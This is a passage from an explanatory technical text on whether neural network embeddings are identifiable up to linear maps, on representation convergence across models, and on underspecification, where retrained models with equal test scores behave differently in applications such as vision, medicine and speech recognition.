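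The embedding resembles a latent variable in that it is unobserved and the model uses it to predict the outputs, but the network computes it directly from the input and it has no prior. The model also does not model the distribution of x, so two models are equivalent if they give the same p(y | x) for every input and output. Without a prior, any uniqueness must come from restrictions on how the embedding produces the outputs. These restrictions are severe, since log p(y | x) is linear in f(x) apart from the normalising sum.

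### Equal outputs imply linearly related embeddings

Suppose that two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have embeddings of the same length M and identical output probabilities. Choose a reference output y₀ and compare it with another output y₁. The normalising sum cancels when we subtract the log probabilities:

log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)].

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Roeder and colleagues repeat the comparison for M different outputs and collect the difference vectors as the columns of a matrix L, or L′ for the second model. This gives

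Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same invertible matrix for every input. The argument resembles the proof for the identifiable VAE but uses outputs in place of time segments.

For example, suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings has the unembeddings (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for dogs and (0, 0) for ships. It gives an image with embedding (2, 1) probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the three classes. A second classifier has the unembeddings (1, 1) for cats, (1, −1) for dogs and (0, 0) for ships. To give the same probabilities, it must assign the image the embedding (1.5, 0.5), whose coordinates are half the sum and half the difference of the first model's coordinates. We could interpret the first model's coordinates as "cat rather than ship" and "dog rather than ship", and the second model's as "animal rather than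 ship" and "cat rather than dog". The outputs give us no reason to prefer either interpretation.

As with any affine ambiguity, individual coordinates and distances can differ between the two models' embeddings, but linear classifiers can recover the same properties of the input from either model's embeddings.

### The diversity condition

The diversity condition requires L and L′ to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 outputs whose unembeddings differ in M independent directions. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-dimensional embeddings and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough outputs. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer cannot meet the condition.

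Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild because randomly chosen unembeddings satisfy it with probability one if there are enough of them. But training could bring the unembeddings close to a lower-dimensional subspace, which would cause the same problem that nearly identical segments cause for the identifiable VAE.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out what the outputs determine when the condition fails. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the embeddings in the cat, dog and ship example and set the third entry of every unembedding to zero. The new coordinate never affects a probability, so it could track the brightness of the image in one model and something unrelated in another. Marconato and colleagues project the embeddings and unembeddings onto the directions that contribute to their dot products. They prove that equal outputs determine these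 projected parts up to invertible linear maps, while the other parts can vary freely, even in nonlinear ways. Models with equal outputs also have the same number of contributing directions, even if their embeddings have different dimensions.

Marconato and colleagues use this result to study a well-known regularity of language models. The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" tends to be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". They show that the two differences are parallel, within the contributing directions, exactly when there is a non-zero constant β such that

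log [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β log [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every text s. This equation involves only the outputs, so either every model with those outputs has the parallel vectors or none does. Outside the contributing directions the vectors need not be parallel. Under similar conditions, the same all-or-none result holds for some properties that a linear classifier can recover, such as whether a text is in English.

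The theorem does not explain why trained models have these regularities. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the regularities reflect patterns in human writing. They also point out that the softmax formula gives every text a non-zero probability, while some texts never occur. No model in the family can therefore match the true distribution exactly, and two well-trained models might differ from it in different ways.

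### Weights and earlier layers

The theorem applies to f and g as functions, so it does not determine the weights that compute them. Nor does it determine the activations in earlier layers, because flexible later layers can undo a change to them, just as a VAE's decoder can undo the twist. Even deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies by a matrix, can have different internal structures and the same outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe analyse such networks in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025).

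Roeder and colleagues measured how similar the representations in four pretrained versions of GPT-2 were to one another, at the last layer and at three earlier ones. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for linear combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations of the other's. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two representations and 0 if they are uncorrelated. To reduce the effect of noise, Roeder and colleagues first kept only the main principal components of each representation. On about 2,000 sentences, the last layers were much more similar across the four models than any of the earlier layers.

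We would expect this from the theory, but it is not a strict test because the four models have different widths and outputs, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The last layer might also be more similar across the models because it is the closest to the training target they all share.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether the theorem holds approximately when the outputs are close. They first measured closeness by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, averaged over inputs. They proved that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the embeddings remain far from linearly related.

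Their proof constructs pairs of such models. A simple case has two-dimensional embeddings and four labels. The labels' unembeddings all have length ρ and point east for cats, north for dogs, west for ships and south for trucks. Each image's embedding has length one and points roughly towards its label's unembedding. The second model is the same except that it swaps the unembeddings for ships and trucks and rotates the embeddings of ship and truck images to match. No linear map can turn the first set of embeddings into the second, because a linear map that leaves east and north unchanged also leaves west and south unchanged.

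With ρ = 10, both models give a probability of 0.9999 to "cat" for a cat image whose embedding points due east in both. The first model gives "truck" a probability of about 5 in 100,000 and "ship" about 2 in a billion, and the second model swaps these two probabilities. As ρ rises from 3 to 10, the KL divergence for this image falls from 0.13 to about 0.0005, but the log odds of "truck" against "ship" move further apart, from 3 in the first model and −3 in the second to 10 and −10.

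The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so this disagreement barely affects it. The proof of linear identifiability relies on log odds, which matter equally for likely and unlikely labels. As ρ grows, the output probabilities become more similar, but the embeddings do not change.

Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect on simulated models of this kind as they increased the length of the unembeddings. The third column shows an alternative distance they propose.

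| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence between outputs | Log-likelihood variance distance | Mean canonical correlation of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 1.3176 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 1.3169 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 1.3171 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 1.3178 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 1.3172 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, but the correlation between the embeddings stays close to zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because the outputs are not exactly equal at any finite length.

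The result also applies to training loss. If every input has a single correct label, both models' losses approach zero as the unembeddings grow, so two nearly perfect classifiers can have unrelated embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that language models' embeddings can differ in a similar way, since only a few next tokens are plausible in many contexts. But the construction shows only that such pairs exist, and training might rarely produce them.

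### Distances that take unlikely outputs into account

The alternative distance gives unlikely labels more influence. For each label y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x). The main component of the distance is

√Var_x[log p(y | x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y | x)/ψ′(y)],

where the prime marks the second model. Dividing by ψ puts the two models' log probabilities on a common scale, and taking the variance removes any constant difference. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest such value over all labels but one, or the largest value of a similar quantity that swaps the roles of labels and inputs, whichever is greater. (Two further terms, which had very little weight in the experiments, make it a proper metric.)

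Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. They measure dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 1, after using each model's unembeddings to put its embeddings in comparable coordinates. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in their experiments dissimilarity rose more slowly than the bound as the distance increased.

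Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove similar results for a simpler distance. A logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and they shift the logits for each input so that their average is zero. If u(x) and u′(x) list the two models' logits, the squared logit distance is

d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is then at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. If the logits barely vary in one of their M directions, μ is small and the bound is weak.

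They also show that a small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if both models give every output a probability of at least τ. The bound is

d² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and at that value the factor in brackets is about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000. Real language models give many tokens much lower probabilities than 1/50,000, so the guarantee would be even weaker.

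### Evidence from trained classifiers

To see whether training produces dissimilar embeddings in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed position. In one model the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. These two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

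The pair shows that models with the same loss can have quite different embeddings, but their outputs also differed substantially. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table. This means that the labels the first model favours are about a third as probable under the second, on a geometric average. With such different outputs, even a robust version of the identifiability theorem would not require similar embeddings. The log-likelihood variance distance was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, unusually few for ten classes, so each cluster has only a couple of close neighbours and a change in the clusters' order makes a large difference.

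The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues has more realistic tests that use distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a trained teacher's outputs, usually by minimising the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs. The table shows results on synthetic images of birds from 33 classes, with ten-dimensional embeddings. Each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a certain crest colour, which the teacher also learned to encode. The students learned only from the teacher's class probabilities or logits. The numbers are averages over five teachers with five students each.

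| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student minimising KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student minimising absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student minimising squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence named the birds most accurately, but a linear model could recover almost no information about the birds' attributes from its embeddings (guessing would score 0.03). On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the correlations with the teacher were 0.52 for KL students and about 0.76 for the other two kinds.

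On the bird images, the students trained on logits ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students could therefore have come closer to the teacher's outputs, and some of the difference in their embeddings may be due to poor optimisation rather than to the use of KL divergence. A fairer comparison would use students that are equally close to the teacher in KL divergence. Training on logits has a drawback too, because the student would copy the teacher's logits for very unlikely labels, which may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

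### Wider networks and more data

Other experiments suggest that dissimilar embeddings become less common as networks get wider. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers on points in a plane, with 20 random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units per layer. They kept only networks with an accuracy above 90%, so complete failures cannot explain the differences. Wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance, and more similar embeddings. Both similarities also varied less across pairs of runs.

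Roeder and colleagues had found a similar trend on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 64-dimensional embeddings to match the top and bottom halves of images without labels. Linear similarity between runs increased with training time, dataset size, and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. In a separate simulation that satisfied all the theorem's assumptions, with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean canonical correlation came close to 1 after about 4,000 training steps.

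No theorem explains why width helps. Larger networks may come closer to the best possible outputs, or training may favour certain solutions among those that fit almost equally well. Nielsen and colleagues mention the early phase of training as one possible influence. If training favours certain solutions, the similarity could depend on the optimiser or the initial weights, much as VAEs align with the true factors because of a convenient choice of encoder.

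### Do large models converge?

Models trained on different data and for different tasks also seem to develop similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models converge to and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results.

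Linear identifiability cannot explain convergence between an image model and a language model, because they do not have the same outputs. The two lines of research also tend to measure similarity differently. Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures and a stronger trend with mutual nearest neighbours, which counts how many of the inputs closest to a given input are the same in both models. This measure can compare models of different widths, but an invertible linear map can change which points are closest. Two language models with identical outputs could therefore score poorly, even though their embeddings are equivalent by the theorem.

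*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we cannot assess the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify which changes of representation count as equivalent. If we allow any linear map, agreement can be trivial. With 2,000 inputs and 4,096-dimensional embeddings, for instance, a linear map can usually transform one model's embeddings into the other's exactly, even if both are random. If we allow only maps that preserve distances, models with different widths and objectives will generally fail to match. The answer also depends on the inputs, since two models could agree on one set and differ on another.

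*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the apparent convergence is an artefact of measurement. Similarity scores can be higher for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned, both when the models are larger and when a comparison combines scores from many layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrated each score against scores obtained after shuffling the data, which destroys any real correspondence between the models. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the results, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for three global measures, including a version of CCA, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The trend remained for measures based on nearest neighbours, which means that larger models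 increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this conclusion. They show that the calibration can itself remove a global trend when applied to the maximum score over many layers, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question. But they agree that the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker kinds of agreement.

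Some of the similarity may also come from the network architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. A high raw score is therefore not evidence that two models have learned the same thing. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining in trained models comes from shared architecture and data statistics, but the two averages do not establish this. Training could have replaced the similarities between random networks with weaker ones that reflect what the models learned, which would also lower the average CKA.

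*Convergence Without Understanding* also finds that similarity is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer, and is strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning fails. Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of GPT-2 were the most similar. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results do not directly conflict, but they show that a claim of convergence depends on the layer and the measure.

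## Same test score, different behaviour: underspecification in applied systems

Two classifiers can have unrelated embeddings and still do the same job. It is more serious when models with equal held-out scores behave differently in use. One case is the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, in which early case counts fix only the growth rate β − 1/D. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.2 a day, both of these settings of the transmission rate β and the duration D fit:

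| | β = 0.4, D = 5 days | β = 0.3, D = 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of people infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Growth rate if everyone halves their contacts | 0 | 0.05 |

The settings also imply different policy outcomes. Halving contacts halves β, which is just enough to stop the growth under the first setting, but infections would still double every two weeks under the second. An analyst who fitted the model once would see only one of these forecasts.

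Doctors could settle this by following patients to measure D. A deep network's weights don't correspond to anything that can be measured independently, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem by retraining working systems and comparing the results.

### Retraining systems in five fields

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) trained each system many times, changing only an arbitrary choice, usually the random seed. It confirmed that the resulting models had similar held-out scores, then ran stress tests. Some of these tests scored subgroups separately or used data from a new source. Others altered one detail of an input to see whether the prediction changed.

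The computer vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. It also used 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
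|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as much on ObjectNet. The larger network was more accurate on every test, though its copies still varied more on the stress tests than on ordinary photographs.

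D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and ten to classify skin conditions. The retinal models had similar held-out scores, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The skin models' scores varied more on some skin types than overall. Part of that extra variation could be noise, since a subgroup contains fewer images than the whole test set.

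For language, they pre-trained the model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, giving 100 models per task. One task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. The models' held-out accuracies were all within about a percentage point of each other, but their accuracies differed much more on sentences designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. The models also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with a gender. The pre-training seed affected this association, so its strength in a model that a developer downloads may depend partly on the random seed someone else used.

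The health-records models predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients. The 15 models came from training three types of recurrent network with five seeds each. Such a model can learn from hospital routine as well as physiology, because the time of a blood test and the choice of tests partly reflect what staff already suspect. D'Amour and colleagues therefore altered the times in the records and removed some laboratory results. When they scored the models by time of day, the spread between models was about 1.2 points on the original records and 1.47 and 1.74 points on altered ones. The increase was much smaller than for pixelated images.

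The genomics example shows that underspecification also occurs in linear regression, not only in deep learning. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so analysts who build a polygenic risk score often pick one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed only in these picks. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied more for non-British participants.

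### Shared failures and scattered failures

A model can also fail in use because the wrong behaviour scores well on its training data. Suppose a hospital puts its sickest patients on one ward and records the ward number. Using the ward number improves predictions on held-out patients from the same hospital, so every well-trained model will use it and do worse at a hospital that assigns wards differently. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch between training and use. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) lists it with poorly curated data among the better-known causes of failure.

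We can distinguish a structural mismatch from underspecification by retraining the model several times. A structural mismatch makes every run fail in the same way, and removing the bad behaviour lowers the held-out score. With underspecification, stress-test results vary between runs, and some runs do better than others without scoring any worse on held-out data.

By this standard, most of the accuracy loss in the vision experiment was not due to the seed. On pixelated images, the average accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. Even a copy two standard deviations above the average would get only about 25% right. On ObjectNet, the average fell by 50 points, and all the copies did almost equally badly. Retraining with different seeds would therefore gain very little.

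Agreement between runs with different seeds doesn't rule out underspecification, because there may be equally good predictors that the training procedure never finds. For instance, VAEs with diagonal encoders are biased towards certain axes even though rotated ones fit equally well. The spread between seeds can therefore understate the problem.

### Six speech recognisers

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a much larger seed effect when they fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a recent language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seed affected little besides the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

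Across the six runs, the word error rate (roughly the percentage of words a system gets wrong) varied by only 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Choosing the run with the lowest error on the audiobooks would have meant choosing the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

Common Voice is also harder, and error rates often vary more when they are higher. Ginjala and colleagues checked this by dividing the standard deviation between seeds by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on the easy audiobooks, 4.7% on a harder set of audiobooks and 18.6% on Common Voice. Some of the increase therefore comes from difficulty, but most comes from the change of source. A version of the model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

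The seed also changed how unequally the system treated different groups. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it spanned 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how much the model compresses the audio. In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression explained 8%. For the gender and age gaps, compression explained about 90%.

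Adding data helped only when the new data were more varied. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours made the runs differ more, while adding 500 hours of less clean speech reduced the seed effect on most measures. Training for three passes over the data instead of one did not help.

### When the differences are noise

Despite the speech results, a difference between runs may not reflect a difference in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation on ordinary test sets comes from their limited size. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, and the highest- and lowest-scoring runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy.

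He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some runs were really better than others, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so a developer who kept the run with the best test score would gain almost nothing on new images.

The explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the fraction of runs that misclassify image i. If a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of the test error between runs is

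(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Suppose that each run has a 50% chance of classifying each of 1,000 test images correctly, and that all runs agree on the other 9,000. The formula gives a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.16 percentage points, although no run is better than any other. For Jordan's classifier, the formula gives 0.145 points, and he measured 0.149. From this small difference, he estimates that true accuracy (accuracy on unlimited images from the same source) has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

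Models with equal accuracy can still give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. Benchmark scores were consistent across seeds, except for two of the 50 runs, whose training loss had spiked. But the models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, this would mean giving the same answer to about 63% of questions. Such disagreement is unimportant if only the average score matters, but if a hospital used such a model, a patient's diagnosis could depend on which run it had installed.

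Jordan found two exceptions to his rule. The first is unstable training. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The second is data from a new source. Networks trained on ImageNet had a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points on ImageNet itself but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. At that level, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point. This supports the main finding of D'Amour and colleagues with a method that removes the noise of a finite test set, although the effect on sketches is small.

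Ginjala and colleagues tested the same thing in speech by enlarging their set of accented recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22 on their measure of inequality between accents, although the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell to a ninth. If the differences between seeds had been noise from the choice of recordings, they should have shrunk too.

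The results of *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, a 2026 study of methods for detecting when a language model is likely to be wrong, fall between these cases. Variation between seeds grew as the test data moved further from the training data, but every seed showed the same overall decline. Averaging one method's results over three datasets reduced the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.05.

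### Claims that one method beats another

Researchers usually support a new method by showing that it scores higher than an old one. If they train each method once, part of the difference is due to the two seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimate how often this would mislead people in medical imaging. For programs that outline organs or tumours, they calculate the standard error of the difference between methods A and B from

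SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here n is the number of test patients, s is the standard deviation of a method's score across patients, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. The formula's last two terms are new. In them, each δ is the standard deviation, across seeds, of a method's average score. Sanchez and colleagues set each δ to one point after reviewing earlier studies.

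Adding patients shrinks the first term but not the seed terms. Even with unlimited patients, the standard error would be √2, or about 1.4 points. A method that appeared one point better would have a 24% chance of being worse, and the gain would have to exceed 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that, with realistic test sets, researchers need gains of more than about three points.

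This threshold is probably too high for large studies. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their seed estimates come from datasets of a few hundred patients, and one test set had only 16. Jordan's analysis suggests that the formula may also count some noise twice, because the variation between seeds on a small test set includes noise from individual patients, some of which the first term already covers.

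Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared ways to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. When they retrained one configuration with new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs. They had allowed only for the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, about ±3.4 points. They judged that the variation from training was roughly twice as large, and withdrew five conclusions.

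Three runs are too few to measure this variation well. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Most of the variation comes from one run, which failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. The three models otherwise behaved similarly, all reasoning in Greek and at similar length.

### How many runs a gain needs

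If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true gain, the number of runs needed for each method is approximately

n = 2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)².

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. The 3.24 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 1.28 for the chance of detection.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds and a new method is really one point better. The formula gives 2 × 3.24², or 21 runs of each method. Detecting a two-point gain would take only six runs of each, but a half-point gain would take 84. With the 4.4-point standard deviation from the Greek models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to run.

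Several recent results would have been misleading with only one random seed. An entry to a 2026 competition, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples, and its error fell from 0.049 to 0.035. Over three new seeds, the average error was about 0.040 at every size. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares ways to train a language model on its own answers. Training on the model's most frequent answers changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. Another method, STaR, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points with every seed.

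Other gains have also persisted when models were retrained. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a 3-billion-parameter language model benefits from first training on artificial strings of nested brackets. Across three seeds, average benchmark scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the change on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. The experiment therefore supports the claim of an overall benefit, but not the claim that this training reliably improves grammar.

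The choice of measure matters too, because benchmark scores vary more between training runs than pre-training loss does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from their runs and estimated that averaging ever more 300-million-parameter language models would lower the pre-training loss to 3.34, compared with 3.43 for ever larger single models. These estimated limits moved by at most 0.02 between seeds, so the gap of 0.09 is unlikely to be seed noise. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that randomness in training can move the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models by two to four points, as much as many claimed improvements in architecture.

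A model's predictions can also change while its loss stays stable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, those of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but those of the smaller models never did. Predictions were less consistent for rare words than for common ones.

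### Other reasons why results fail to replicate

Seed variation can explain why a small gain disappears when another team repeats an experiment. Some replications fail for other reasons, and some of those have larger effects than seed variation.

A replication can fall short because of settings that the original paper may not report. When Jordan removed data augmentation, which means training on shifted and flipped copies of images, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.4% to 87.5%. A team that did not know about the augmentation would fall short by about seven points, almost 50 times the standard deviation between seeds.

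Tuning also matters when comparing methods. Weight decay is a setting that discourages large weights, and Kim and colleagues found that the best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. A new method could beat a baseline in every run when the baseline uses the usual value, but lose once the baseline is properly tuned.

Test questions can also leak into the training data, which raises scores without improving the model's ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that standard checks had missed such contamination in their benchmark. All 12 of their fine-tuned models also appeared to have lost common-sense ability, by three points on average, but when they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The original result was wrong even though it had replicated perfectly across training runs, so more seeds would only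 have increased their confidence in it.

Publishing the seed doesn't solve the problem either. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much variation as changing the whole seed, although this depends on how long the model is trained. Small differences between computers could therefore change the result of a repeated run.

### Stress tests, repeated runs, ensembles and constraints

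D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. In the speech study, a test on volunteers' recordings revealed differences that had not shown up on the audiobooks. But a stress test finds only the problems its designers think to look for. Ginjala and colleagues warn that ordinary validation can catch runs with unstable accuracy but not those that treat groups unequally. Developers who choose a seed by its stress-test score also need to check it on fresh data, because it may have scored well on the stress-test examples by chance.

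Repeated runs are the right way to compare methods, because a claim about a method concerns all the models it might produce. They are less useful to a hospital, which installs one model and needs to know how that model behaves. A comparison can also require too many runs to be practical. For one measure of inequality between accents, Ginjala and colleagues calculated that detecting a moderate difference would take 94 seeds, which they describe as more than anyone will train.

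Averaging the predictions of several runs, known as ensembling, reduces dependence on any one seed. In a study of cancer spread to lymph nodes, reviewed by Sanchez and colleagues, ensembling cut the standard deviation from 2.4 points to 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that it can also improve predictions, possibly because different runs learn different useful features. They trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement, while avoiding most of the extra computation of running eight models.

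However, D'Amour and colleagues caution that ensembles have limits. In the example of the disease score that depends on gene A, when genes A and B vary independently, the predictor that uses gene A has an error of 1 and the one that uses gene B has an error of 3. Averaging their predictions gives an error of 1.5, which is better than choosing one of them at random but worse than using gene A alone. If nearly all the runs had relied on gene B, the error of the averaged prediction would have been close to 3.

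Added constraints can do more, because they supply information missing from the training data. A biologist who knew that only gene A affected the disease could exclude gene B, with almost no drop in the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues argue for such constraints, based on knowledge of the application. More varied training data can have a similar effect, as the additional speech recordings did. For most image and language systems, though, it is hard to write down what the model should rely on.

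A false constraint can also remove the disagreement between fits that would have alerted users to the problem. If epidemiologists fixed the duration of infectiousness at 5 days when it was really 10, every fit to the early case counts would predict a peak with 15% of people infected, half the true figure.
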